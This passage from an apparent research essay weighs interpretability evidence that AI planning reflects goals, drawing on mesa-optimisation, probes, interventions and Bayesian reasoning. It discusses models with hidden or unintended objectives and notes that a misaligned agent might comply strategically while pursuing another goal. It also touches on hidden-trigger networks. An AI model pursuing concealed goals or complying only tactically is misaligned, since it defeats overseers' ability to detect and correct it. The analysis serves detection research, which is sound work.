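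Nainani and colleagues made the same comparison for computer programs. They took 60 short programming problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B could solve and looked for planning in its solutions. They classed 13 solutions as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 unlabelled. The base model solved all 11 of the problems that the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 it had planned. If the six failures had fallen at random among the 24 problems, all six would have been in the planned group only about 1.3% of the time. However, the base model may have failed on those problems because they were harder.

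In one of these problems, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. The solution contains a comma and, eight tokens later, a "1" that selects that element. Suppressing features for "1" made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. In another, the model had to calculate a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with *n* layers. It used the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. Suppressing features for the "2" made it switch to a different, incorrect method.

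These examples are weaker evidence of planning than they seem because the earliest planning feature in both appears in the network's first layer, at the word "sorted" in one case and at "find" in the problem description in the other. Subtracting a feature there is close to editing the word itself. A third example avoids this problem. Just before the model wrote the first line of code, a feature for "sort" was active in layer 17. When the researchers suppressed it, the model never sorted the list and its program failed. This is better evidence, but of a shorter plan, because the model normally writes "sort" almost immediately.

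The base model could plan too, but sometimes planned badly. In the tetrahedral problem, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign feature led it to the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines plans rather than creating the ability to plan. Their results support this for a few problems in one small model. The failure fits mistaken pursuit, since the competing plan was still an attempt at the assigned problem.

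Reinforcement learning might have a greater effect. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may face more pressure to plan when they learn from text they have written themselves, because a badly chosen "a" then stays in the sentence. They did not test this conjecture.

### Does a readable future mean a plan?

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make a much broader claim about planning in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. According to Hanna and Ameisen, the team asked models to write stories and used probes on the prompt's activations to predict properties of the upcoming text. The team took the probes' success as evidence of planning.

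In the animal-story test described earlier, Hanna and Ameisen repeated one version of this experiment. The probe's F1 score was 0.6 to 0.7 in almost every layer of Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used. The score came close to 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B but stayed below 0.5 for the other Qwen3 models.

The two groups disagree about what this means. Patching in activations from another prompt changed the animal less than 30% of the time, and seldom to the other prompt's animal. Hanna and Ameisen add that little in the sentences prepares for a specific animal. One sentence introduced a "small, curious fox", but those adjectives could describe many other animals.

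Their experiment gives good reason not to infer a plan from a successful probe, but it doesn't show that the model had no plan. They acknowledge that several representations may be involved, and they changed only those at the last token. They also note that the intervention worked better on Llama-3-8B than on the Qwen-3 models. The animal could still be an example of forward planning, but neither group's evidence establishes that.

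### How the task affects the horizon

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided probes by measuring mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities *A* and *B*, it is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where the sum runs over every pair of possible values. If *A* and *B* are independent, the result is zero. If they always match and have four equally likely values, it is two bits.

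Activations contain too many numbers for a direct calculation, so the researchers trained an auxiliary network to compress each set of activations into one of a limited number of codes. They then compared the code for everything the model had computed on the prompt with the code for its final activations at each later token. The researchers trained the models from scratch on artificial tasks, using the same architecture as GPT-3 Small, an early and very small language model.

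On strings generated by an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token after the first. It stayed high on a path-finding task, in which the prompt listed the connections in a network of numbered nodes and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. When the path had two intermediate nodes, the prompt's activations contained more information about the second than about the first. We would expect this if the model worked backward from the goal.

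Ustaomeroglu and colleagues gave a model path-finding problems, each with two correct paths and a decoy path that shared no nodes with them. When the model solved a problem, they measured how much information its activations contained about the correct path it had not used. On short paths, the activations contained 7.6 times as much information about this unused path as about the decoy. On longer paths, with four intermediate nodes, the ratio fell to 1.45.

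The researchers interpret this as awareness of alternatives, but it could also come from a simpler process that marks every node next to the start or the goal. This process would mark both intermediate nodes on a short path but only two of the four on a longer one, which would also help explain why the ratio fell. Since the researchers did not change any activations, their results can't show whether the model compared the paths or used the alternative at all.

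Training models to predict several tokens at once should encourage planning more directly than next-token training. On long paths, models trained this way solved 85% of the problems, compared with 60% for next-token training, and the ratio for the alternative path was 1.82 rather than 1.45. On short paths, both accuracy and the ratio were slightly lower. The task affected the horizon much more consistently than the training objective did.

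### How short these plans are

In the "accountant" example, the model plans the word that follows the article. Haiku's plan for "rabbit" covers one line of verse, and the plan in the sorting program covers eight tokens. Each plan has no further use once the model has written the planned word. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning several tokens ahead was rare even in Qwen-3 14B.

The failures that worry people about AI agents involve much longer sequences. An agent that pursued an unintended goal might search for files, run programs and read the results over hundreds of steps. Its goal would have to influence many separate plans and persist despite unexpected results, which a feature for "rabbit" at a line break does not do.

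Some of the short plans are also easy to override. When several animals remained but Hanna and Ameisen gave the 14B and 32B models the wrong verb, "is", the models tended to write "1" to match it. They wrote the correct number after "are". After the wrong article, models sometimes still wrote the planned word, but even the best did so only 30% to 40% of the time.

A model can also write a longer plan into its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before an answer, and then follow it step by step. Short internal plans therefore don't limit how far ahead a complete agent can plan, but because the plans are short, we can learn less from these experiments about hidden aims. Hanna and Ameisen propose looking for such aims by tracing circuits back from broader actions, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, instead of from a single word. They note that little earlier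 work has attempted this.

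## Does internal search make a goal-directed explanation more probable?

The worry that a trained network might plan for goals of its own predates most of the evidence that networks plan. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system itself represents. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching.

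Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that searches through possible plans, that network is also an optimiser, called a mesa-optimiser. The objective the network uses to score plans is its mesa-objective. The designers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective. Training keeps weights that produce good outputs, so the network can end up with any mesa-objective that leads to those outputs on the training tasks.

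Suppose we train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that searches for routes to red things would earn the same reward as one that searches for routes to doors. In new mazes with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the red-seeking agent would plan efficient routes to the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues expect such an agent to pursue its own objective more reliably than the training objective in new surroundings, because it computes its actions from its own objective. Langosco and colleagues later produced failures that look like this, but they did not establish that their agents were searching.

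### Why training might produce search

Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks favour networks that search. They measure optimisation in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has *P* bits to spend on an environment made up of *N* situations, each of which needs a different strategy. Building a network that can do *x* bits of searching in whatever situation it meets costs *f*(*x*) bits. Training has to divide the rest among all the situations, so the total for each one is

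(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

For illustration, if *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*², then with 10 situations the total is highest when the network does 5 bits of searching, out of the 102.5 bits that go into each situation. With 50 situations, the total is highest at 25 bits of searching out of 32.5. Training can't prepare the network in detail for so many situations, so the network does better if it works out what to do when it reaches each one.

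Its inventors admit that this is a toy model. They add that a program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of all the turns in one long maze, and that training tends to favour simple solutions. But pressure to compute quickly favours ready-made rules. Training also improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of its parts are in place.

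*Institutional AI* (2026) repeats the arguments from variety and simplicity and concludes that mesa-optimisation is likely in capable systems. Hubinger and colleagues more cautiously called the conditions that produce it very poorly understood. Their view that recurrent networks are especially likely to develop search has some support from the Sokoban network, which is recurrent and developed something close to search when trained on 900,000 varied levels.

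For explaining failures, however, the important step is inferring a goal from search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a network that searches will have a coherent objective. In a footnote, they call this assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such an objective.

### An argument in five premises

Suppose researchers look inside the grid-world agent that keeps walking to the red box and discover that it plans. They could argue for a goal-directed explanation of its failure from five premises:

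1. The network contains a planning mechanism.
2. Such mechanisms are more common in goal-directed systems than in others.
3. The mechanism was active in the episodes in which the agent failed.
4. It was planning toward the unintended outcome.
5. The agent's actions followed the plan.

A network can plan in some tasks and not in others, so evidence of a planning mechanism in one task doesn't establish that the network plans in another. Qwen-3 14B prepares for a noun when it chooses between "a" and "an" but prepares very little for a rhyme. The grid-world agent might plan its way around walls and still approach red things out of habit. Researchers can address this objection by looking for planning in the kind of task where the failure occurred.

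Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as containing an explicitly represented objective, so anyone who found one would only need to work out what the objective was. In the Sokoban network, researchers found competing routes and a measure of strength that determines which one the network takes, but no separate objective. Whether such a mechanism is evidence of a goal depends on how often similar mechanisms occur in systems with goals and in systems without them.

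Goal-directed systems plausibly plan more often than others, because comparing the consequences of actions is useful only to a system that can rank them, whereas a habit works without any comparison. But if, say, 95% of goal-directed networks contain a planning mechanism and so do 90% of the others, finding one hardly changes the odds that a network is goal-directed. The theory of mesa-optimisers makes this problem worse, because if varied tasks push every capable network toward search, networks that fail through noise or habit will usually contain search as well.

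A system that has goals can still fail because of a habit or a fault, rather than because it was acting on those goals. Finding a planning mechanism is therefore most informative when it was unclear whether the network planned at all, as with a chess network that chooses its move in a single pass. When everyone already expects a system to plan, deciding whether a failure was goal-directed depends mostly on evidence about that failure.

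The planning mechanism may have been idle or broken when the agent failed. Agents often fail in unfamiliar surroundings, where their planning may also stop working, as it did when the Sokoban network's routes faded on very large boards. Researchers should therefore decode the plan during the failing episodes. But they have usually trained the probe on ordinary episodes, so it may also fail in unfamiliar surroundings. They can check this by testing the probe in equally unfamiliar layouts where the agent succeeds. If it works there but detects no plan in the failing episodes, the agent probably had none.

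Researchers may find the unintended outcome represented inside a network that isn't planning to bring it about. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) explains this problem in terms of propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be. He points out that a system might represent an earthquake because it believes one has happened or because it has an earthquake as its goal. Researchers can't tell which from the active concepts alone, or even whether the system is representing an instruction to do something or not to do it.

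A route to the red box could also be an option that the network is about to reject. The Sokoban network formed plans that led into dead ends before abandoning them, and someone who decoded such a plan too early would have predicted a move the network never made. Researchers can address this by tracking the plan over time and checking which route remains when the agent moves.

The surviving plan may still not control the action. In the forgotten chess puzzles, Leela's look-ahead supported the winning move, but the network played another. To test for this in the grid world, researchers could erase the route to the red box from the agent's activations. If the agent still walks there, the plan probably didn't cause it to. If it stops or goes elsewhere, and similar edits to unrelated activations have no such effect, the plan was probably responsible.

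Once researchers have confirmed all of this, malfunction becomes a much less likely explanation. Noise doesn't produce routes that bend around new walls, and a habit such as drifting right wouldn't disappear when the plan was removed. A more elaborate habit might still explain the behaviour, for example one that marks anything red as a destination, to which the planner then finds a route. But an agent with that habit would be hard to distinguish from one with the goal of reaching red things, since it would plan routes to them wherever they were.

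### What the plan is for

Evidence of planning helps distinguish goal-directed explanations from malfunction much more than it helps distinguish one goal-directed explanation from another. Capable systems plan whether or not their goals are the intended ones, so a planned route to the red box fits both confusion about colours and a goal of reaching red things. In the blocked corridors, the Sokoban network followed wrong plans, so its failures met the last three premises fairly well, but it was most likely still trying to solve the level.

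Hubinger and colleagues keep these cases apart too. They call a mesa-optimiser pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective on past training data but not in all the situations it might meet. They explicitly distinguish this from the case where a network has the right objective and makes mistakes. Three of their examples, all cleaning robots, show how little a plan may reveal about its purpose:

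| What the robot optimises | When it would stop cleaning properly |
|---|---|
| The number of times it sweeps a dusty floor | When it can scatter the dust and sweep again |
| The amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner | When it finds soil in a potted plant |
| Having as little stuff in existence as possible | When it learns that cleaning doesn't destroy dirt |

In an ordinary dusty room, all three would plan to go to the dirt and remove it, and so would a robot whose goal was simply a clean floor. A perfect readout of the next fifty movements might be the same for all four.

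Decoding the expected results of a plan does not always show what the agent's goal is. In another example from the same paper, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that maximises button presses and an agent that maximises lamplight both press the button as often as they can. If researchers decode "press the button, then the lamp comes on", the lamp may be the goal or just a consequence that the agent has learned to predict. The delayed reward contains enough information to show that the lamp is what is rewarded, but training selects agents only for their behaviour, which is the same for both.

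To find out what a plan is for, researchers have to change the value of its end state, as psychologists do with animals in devaluation experiments. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a version in which a rat has learned to find water in a maze and the experimenter moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little further training, psychologists take this as evidence of a goal, because a rat acting from habit would keep going there for longer.

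For the grid-world agent, an equivalent test would make the red box worthless while leaving its colour and position unchanged. If the agent knows this and stops planning routes to the box, it was approaching the box for the sake of something else. If it keeps planning them, it may want to reach red things for their own sake, or it may not have understood the change. Interpreting the result still depends on what the agent believes, so researchers would need a separate test of whether it had learned that the box was worthless.

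Better information should also affect the two kinds of agent differently. A robot that wants a clean floor but overlooks dirt under the sofa will do better once it can see the dirt. The robot that wants less stuff to exist cleans well only because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, and it will do worse once it learns the truth. Hubinger and colleagues call the second case suboptimality alignment, and it shows that a system which behaves well may not be safe to improve. If a failure disappears when the agent gets more accurate beliefs or more time to plan, this favours mistaken pursuit. The evidence is weaker if the extra information also tells the agent what its designers want, because an agent with another goal might then have a reason to comply.

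### When researchers find no search

If researchers look for search in an agent and find none, a goal-directed explanation of the agent's failure becomes less probable only to the extent that their methods would have found any search that was there and that agents with goals usually need search.

Research on the Sokoban network gives reason for caution about the methods. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network did not search, but Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, identified a form of backtracking in such a network. The earlier researchers had tested for search in roughly the form programmers write it, and there was no reason to expect training to produce that form.

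That network is also tiny compared with large language models. According to *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), researchers still face significant problems in scaling interpretability methods and ensuring that their explanations are faithful to the network, so these methods can't yet replace behavioural testing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes better detection of critical behaviours as a hope. If a method misses search in half of the networks that have it and never gives false alarms, finding nothing only halves the odds that a network uses search.

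Agents may also pursue goals without searching, as AlphaGo's policy network seems to do. Training can do the searching in advance and leave the network with rules that usually lead to the same result as a search. Such an agent would be at a disadvantage when none of its rules fit the situation, but it could still do a great deal of damage when one of them does.

An explicit representation of the goal may also be unnecessary. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) in which cells in the brains of mice tracked how far the animals had got through a task. On Rajcic and Søgaard's reading, the mice could reach their goals by following this progress, without representing the goals themselves. A network that worked in a similar way would contain no stored representation of the red box.

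Some goals don't take the form researchers would most naturally look for. In reinforcement learning, people usually describe a goal as a reward for each experience, which the agent adds up over time. Abel and Ho report a theorem that every finite environment of the standard kind has some division of strategies into good and bad that no such reward can express if it depends only on the latest experience. For example, an agent might have to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No single step is right or wrong in itself, so a search for the value the agent places on each step would find nothing useful.

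Finding no search is more informative when the network is small and researchers understand almost all of it, or when they discover what it does instead. If the grid-world agent turns out to contain the rule "step toward the largest red area", and this rule accounts for all its steps, there is no need to posit an undetected planner. Putting a wall in front of the red area would test whether the agent has only this rule.

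### Two views of what a goal is

In all of these tests, a goal is something inside the agent that its actions or plans serve. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed an influential alternative, the intentional stance, in which we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe the stance as one level of explanation, which we can use when a system is too complex to explain by its physics or design. Several ascriptions can be equally valid if each predicts well. The behavioural methods of Orseau, MacDermott and their colleagues belong to this tradition.

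The rival view is that goals are inner states that cause actions. Hubinger and colleagues similarly define optimisation by its internal mechanism. On AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Hubinger contrasted this definition with Dennett's stance (2021). He and his colleagues argue that behaviour alone is too permissive a standard. We can assign an objective even to a brick by saying that it aims to do exactly what it does, but this objective predicts nothing we didn't already know.

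The views disagree about the lookup table, which takes the same steps as the planner on every grid it covers. A follower of Dennett can ascribe the same goal to both on those grids. But someone who thinks of goals as inner causes would say the table has no goal, because it doesn't use one to choose its steps.

The argument from planning to goals doesn't depend on whether goals are inner causes or a means of prediction. If they are inner causes, a planning mechanism is part of what researchers are looking for, and finding one supports the conclusion that the agent has a certain kind of inner state. If they are a means of prediction, the mechanism is evidence that treating the agent as if it had a goal will continue to work in situations nobody has tried. For example, a planner is likely to find another way when a new wall blocks its route, so the goal will still predict its behaviour.

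Chalmers wants to use internal evidence to identify goals without assuming that AI systems have minds. He takes the problem from the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how we could work out what a person believes and wants from all the physical facts about them. For an AI system, we would start from its computations and, where relevant, its surroundings. Chalmers calls this task propositional interpretability. He uses "goal" broadly enough that even a thermostat has one, such as a temperature of 70 degrees.

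His long-term aim is a "thought log" that records a system's goals, beliefs and probabilities as they change. In a simple chess example, the log contains the goal of winning the game, a judgement that moving the queen to f8 will probably win it, the goal of making that move, and finally the move. The probes in the chess and Sokoban studies decode the moves, which are something like the last part of such a log. We supply the goal of winning because we know what the network's training rewarded. That is a reasonable guess when the network plays well, but we can't assume the network has that goal when it fails.

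Chalmers sees a practical reason why probes have had more success with belief-like states than with goals. Researchers can label a network's representation of an Othello board because they can see where the pieces are. They can't label its goals without already knowing what they are. They could train networks for different goals and use those goals as labels, but training a network for a goal doesn't guarantee that it acquires that goal.

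He distinguishes two kinds of evidence for what an internal state represents: what the state correlates with (information) and what the system does because of it (use). Probes measure information, while steering and patching test use. Goals depend heavily on use because, roughly, a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. An intervention that changes the destination, and with it the whole plan, is therefore much better evidence of a goal than a successful probe.

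### Whether goal-directedness can be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that goal-directedness is an objective property that can be measured. In their view, a measurement shows how well a system fits the model someone has chosen to describe it. The earlier example of the triangle that switched balloons partly supports them, because the verdict changed when the researchers' model allowed agents to change goals. But once researchers have specified what a red-seeker and a green-seeker would do, the agent's path can fit one much better than the other, whatever the researchers prefer.

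Their worry about granularity is similar. It may be impossible to say whether a mouse wants this cheese, any cheese or just food, or whether a tennis player wants to win or to win by a certain margin. Goals probably are indeterminate in this way, but we seldom need the finest description to explain a failure. We need to know whether the agent will go to the red box when the green one is available and clearly visible, and that can have a definite answer even if many finer distinctions don't.

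They also argue that different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways, which philosophers call multiple realisability. This is a good objection to a universal goal detector, but a weaker one to studying one network at a time, as the Sokoban researchers did. Different internal numbers also don't always mean different goals. Abel and Ho point out that we can double all the values an agent assigns to outcomes and add five to each without changing which outcomes it prefers. Researchers comparing agents should therefore compare the preferences that the numbers produce.

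They also object that the environment partly determines what a goal is. A mouse may be looking for cheese although it is only aware of looking for something yellow, and an astronaut heading for the Evening Star is heading for Venus whether or not she knows it. Now suppose the grid-world agent has a single representation for "box of the right colour", which responds to both red and green. Because it acquired this representation from green boxes, we might call its walk to the red box a mistaken pursuit of its goal. We might instead say that its goal was always broad enough to include red boxes. The agent's internals alone may not determine which description is correct.

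Chalmers replies to this kind of objection that we can either include facts about the environment in the interpretation or use descriptions that depend only on the system's internal state, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". Either option would work for the grid world. Knowing that the agent approaches whatever activates its box representation is enough to predict that it will go to red boxes, and its training history can determine how we describe the failure.

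### The experiment with 1,000 networks

To support their case against internal measures, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. Each task was to separate two clouds of points, whose average position and spread differed between the tasks. They then used a second classifier to predict each network's task from its raw weights. Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, this classifier did no better than chance, and neither did a non-linear version. They conclude that networks do not directly encode their goals and that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

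The conclusion is much broader than the experiment. These networks only sort points and don't choose means to an end, so "goal" here means the task a network was trained to do. The weights of a linear classifier determine where it draws the line between two groups. When the groups are far apart, many lines will separate them, and some may also work for the other task. The networks' weights could then overlap for reasons unrelated to how planning agents represent goals.

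The experiment also classifies raw weights, which few interpretability researchers rely on. Probes for plans read a network's activations in a particular situation, whereas its weights are the same in every situation. The work that Rajcic and Søgaard were criticising, Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), also used activations. Xu and Rivera trained language models with either sparse or dense feedback, and a classifier learned to distinguish the resulting activations, even across different sets of mathematics problems. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a fair question about whether sparse feedback makes a model goal-directed, but a failure to classify raw weights doesn't answer it.

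The result doesn't generalise, even for raw weights. Kurtenbach and Shamir (2025), in *An open dataset of neural networks for hypernetwork research*, trained 10,000 small image classifiers, each to recognise one of ten kinds of object, such as churches or parachutes. A simple classifier given a network's 91,481 weights identified which kind of object the network was trained to recognise 72% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, even though many of the networks were poor at their task.

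Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, used recurrent networks trained to imitate simple machines. The table shows how often the best classifier identified the right answer from the weights alone.

| What the classifier had to identify | Best accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 5 machines a network imitated | 100% | 20% |
| Which of 100 random automata a network imitated | 46% | 1% |
| Whether the "SingleDirect" machine had a hidden trigger | 100% | 50% |
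| Whether the "Parity" machine had a hidden trigger | 71% | 50% |
| Whether the "SingleInvert" machine had a hidden trigger | 55% | 50% |

The trigger was a sequence of three commands that made the machine invert its next three outputs. The SingleInvert result resembles Rajcic and Søgaard's finding, but the other results contradict it. Whether two tasks leave distinguishable traces in the weights evidently depends on the tasks and the networks, so one pair of tasks can't establish a general rule.

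But these successes don't show that anyone has read a goal from a network's weights, because a classifier might instead recognise the training images or some other trace of the training process. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) found in *Classifying the classifier* that even a small run of consecutive weights can reveal a great deal about how a network was trained. In the maze with red doors, the door-seeker and the red-seeker would have had the same training, so a classifier that recognised the training would give the same answer for both.

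A fairer test of Rajcic and Søgaard's claim would need planning agents that behave alike in training but seek different things afterwards. Researchers would have to use the agents' activations in the training mazes to predict which agents would later go to the blue doors and which to the red objects.

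## How to weigh the two kinds of evidence together

Researchers who have both a record of an agent's behaviour and a finding from inside its network can combine them with Bayes' rule. Let *B* be the behaviour, *M* the internal finding and *H* one of the possible explanations of the failure. If the explanation is true, the probability of observing both is

P(B, M | H) = P(B | H) × P(M | B, H)

where the vertical bar means "given". The first factor is how probable the behaviour is under the explanation. The second is how probable the internal finding is, under the same explanation, in an agent that has already behaved this way. It is easy to leave the *B* out of the second factor, and doing so can exaggerate the evidence.

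Suppose that out of every 1,000 grid-world agents that malfunction, 100 contain a planner and 20 keep walking to the red box. (These numbers, like all the grid-world probabilities in this section, are illustrative.) A planner can get a faulty agent around walls that would otherwise stop it, so planners are more common among the 20 than among the full 1,000. If 6 of the 20 contain a planner, the second factor is 6/20 = 0.3, compared with 100/1,000 = 0.1 for all malfunctioning agents.

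The rule also works in the other order. We could start with the probability that a malfunctioning agent contains a planner, 0.1, and multiply it by the probability that a malfunctioning agent with a planner walks to the red box, 6/100 = 0.06. The product is 0.006, the same as 0.02 × 0.3. We therefore get the same result whether we treat the discovery of a planner as further evidence or use it to change the prior before looking at the behaviour, but we can't do both.

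### The red box in numbers

Suppose we start with probabilities of 0.6 for malfunction, 0.3 for mistaken pursuit and 0.1 for another goal. The agent then repeatedly walks to the red box in new layouts. Only some malfunctions, mistakes and unintended goals would lead it there, so we give this behaviour a fairly low probability under each explanation: 0.02 under malfunction, 0.05 under mistaken pursuit and 0.20 under another goal. The behaviour therefore favours another goal over malfunction by 10 to 1. Earlier, ten steps favoured a red-seeker over a random mover by 42 to 1. The ratio is lower here because malfunctions now include habits, some of which lead to the red box.

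Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.012, 0.015 and 0.020. Dividing each product by their total, 0.047, makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The table shows the same calculation for two internal findings.

| | Malfunction | Mistaken pursuit | Other goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| *Probability of walking to the red box* | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| After the behaviour | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
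| *Probability of finding a planner* | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| After finding a planner | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| *Probability that the plan ends at the red box* | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| After decoding the plan | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Finding a planner makes malfunction much less probable, but the odds between the other two explanations stay at 3 to 4, because an agent needs a planner about as much for an unintended goal as for the intended one. Decoding the plan during the failing episodes does help tell those two explanations apart, at least with these numbers.

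The result depends heavily on the 0.15, which is based on the assumption that an agent pursuing the green box would seldom plan to end at the red one, even when it keeps walking there. That could be right if, for example, touching any box ends the episode and the agent's routes to the green box often run through the red one. But if the most plausible mistake is confusing the two colours, the agent would plan to end at the red box just as a red-seeker would. Replacing 0.15 with 0.8 gives final probabilities of 0.01, 0.42 and 0.56, and the odds between the two goal-directed explanations stay at 3 to 4. Researchers should therefore work out which mistakes could have produced the behaviour, and what plan each would involve, before they decode a plan.

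The order in which we use the two kinds of evidence doesn't matter. Suppose that 0.9 of the agents in both goal-directed groups contain a planner, whether or not they walk to the red box. Someone who finds the planner first goes from priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.14, 0.64 and 0.21. Seeing the behaviour then takes them to 0.10, 0.38 and 0.51, as in the table. If they counted the planner again by mistake, multiplying by 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, the probability of malfunction would drop to 0.04 without any new evidence.

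### Counting the same fact twice

Double counting is harder to notice when the same fact appears in two forms. Researchers usually train a probe for plans on the agent's own later actions, as Bush and colleagues did for Sokoban. The probe will use anything in the activations that predicts those actions, even if it isn't a plan.

Suppose the grid-world agent merely drifts to the right and the red box is on the right. Its activations contain the box's location and a signal for stepping right, and a probe can learn from many episodes to combine the two and predict that the agent will end up at the red box. The probe would make the same prediction for an agent that seeks red and for one that confuses the colours. We already knew from the behaviour that the agent goes to the red box, so the prediction adds no new information.

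To correct for this, we replace the likelihoods in the last step of the table with nearly equal ones, such as 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95. The probabilities then change from 0.10, 0.38 and 0.51 to 0.10, 0.37 and 0.53. The other-goal explanation gains two percentage points, compared with 35 in the original calculation.

Even a probe of this kind can provide information that isn't in the record of where the agent went. It may decode the destination several steps before the agent's path reveals it, or show the plan changing, as the Sokoban probes did when a wall appeared on the planned route. To judge how much a probe adds, researchers can ask how well they could have predicted its output from the behaviour alone. If they could have predicted it almost perfectly under every explanation, the probe can't help them choose between the explanations.

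### When the probe is wrong

Now suppose that researchers have a probe without this defect, for example one they developed on other agents whose plans they know. It will still make errors. Under each explanation, the probability that it reports a plan ending at the red box is

P(report) = P(plan there) × hit rate + P(no such plan there) × false-alarm rate

With a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probability of a report is 0.135 under malfunction, about 0.18 under mistaken pursuit and 0.73 under another goal. The errors do little harm here, but they do much more if researchers try the probe on 12 layers and claim success if any layer gives a report. If the layers' false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

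| How researchers looked for the plan | Malfunction | Mistaken pursuit | Other goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a probe that makes no errors | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| In one layer chosen in advance | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| In 12 layers, counting any success | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

Neighbouring layers hold similar information, so their errors would not be fully independent and the true effect would probably be smaller. Researchers can easily correct for it by choosing the layer on one set of episodes and testing it on another, or by requiring stronger evidence from each layer when they search many.

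*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of places they tested. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model. The activations of an untrained BERT with random weights still correlated with whether film reviews were positive or negative, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

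A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. For probes that beat chance by a wider margin, the paper turns the usual comparison with a random network into a statistical test, using many randomised copies. If *b* of *n* copies do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (n + 1)

Twenty copies are enough to get just below the usual threshold of 0.05, provided that none of them matches the trained network.

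Running the test with 100 randomised copies changed the conclusions considerably. Sentiment probes beat random guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the researchers could not distinguish them statistically from probes on the randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information, according to the paper, because the numbers representing each word already carry much of it and random layers don't destroy it. In a third experiment, on a small language model called Pythia-160m, the initial representations of place names already contained a good deal of information about where the places are. Training added to this information in the later layers, compared with randomised copies.

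For the red box, however, a random network is the wrong comparison. A malfunctioning agent has been through training, and its activations may predict its path well, while those of a random network don't. A probe could easily pass the test against random networks, and researchers still wouldn't know how often it reports a plan in a trained agent that has none. They would need to estimate that false-alarm rate by training agents to follow simple habits and running the probe on those. Such agents are easy to train in a grid world, but it is much harder to train ones that convincingly resemble a large language model.

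Repeating the measurement doesn't always help. If the probe responds to a red box being in view, rather than to the red box being the destination, it will make the same error in every episode. A hundred identical readings would then provide little more evidence than one.

### Why interventions and new situations add more

A probe shows what correlates with the agent's usual behaviour. When researchers change the activations, they create a situation they haven't observed before, so they can't predict what the agent will do from earlier observations alone. Several explanations that fit all of those observations may predict different results.

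*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a simple system. Its input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If researchers switch off B, the output still always equals *X*, so A alone seems to explain it. If they switch off A instead, B alone seems to. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. But if the researchers set A to 1 while *X* is 0, the output becomes 1, which is impossible if only B matters. Doing the same with B rules out A alone, so both units must affect the output.

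The paper also proves that if one of the candidate explanations answers every question exactly, asking more questions can only reduce the number of candidates that fit. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidates.

If researchers erase the agent's plan and the agent still walks to the red box, the plan may have had no influence, or it may have been one of two mechanisms that were each enough to take the agent there. To find out, they could use a grid without a red box and write a route to an empty corner into the agent's activations. If the agent follows that route, its plans control its steps, at least when nothing competes with them.

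Suppose researchers start with the corrected probabilities of 0.10, 0.37 and 0.53, then change the destination in the agent's activations to a corner, and the agent goes there. If this result has a probability of 0.2 under malfunction and 0.8 under each of the other two explanations, the probabilities become 0.03, 0.40 and 0.57. As with finding the planner, the odds between the two goal-directed explanations don't change.

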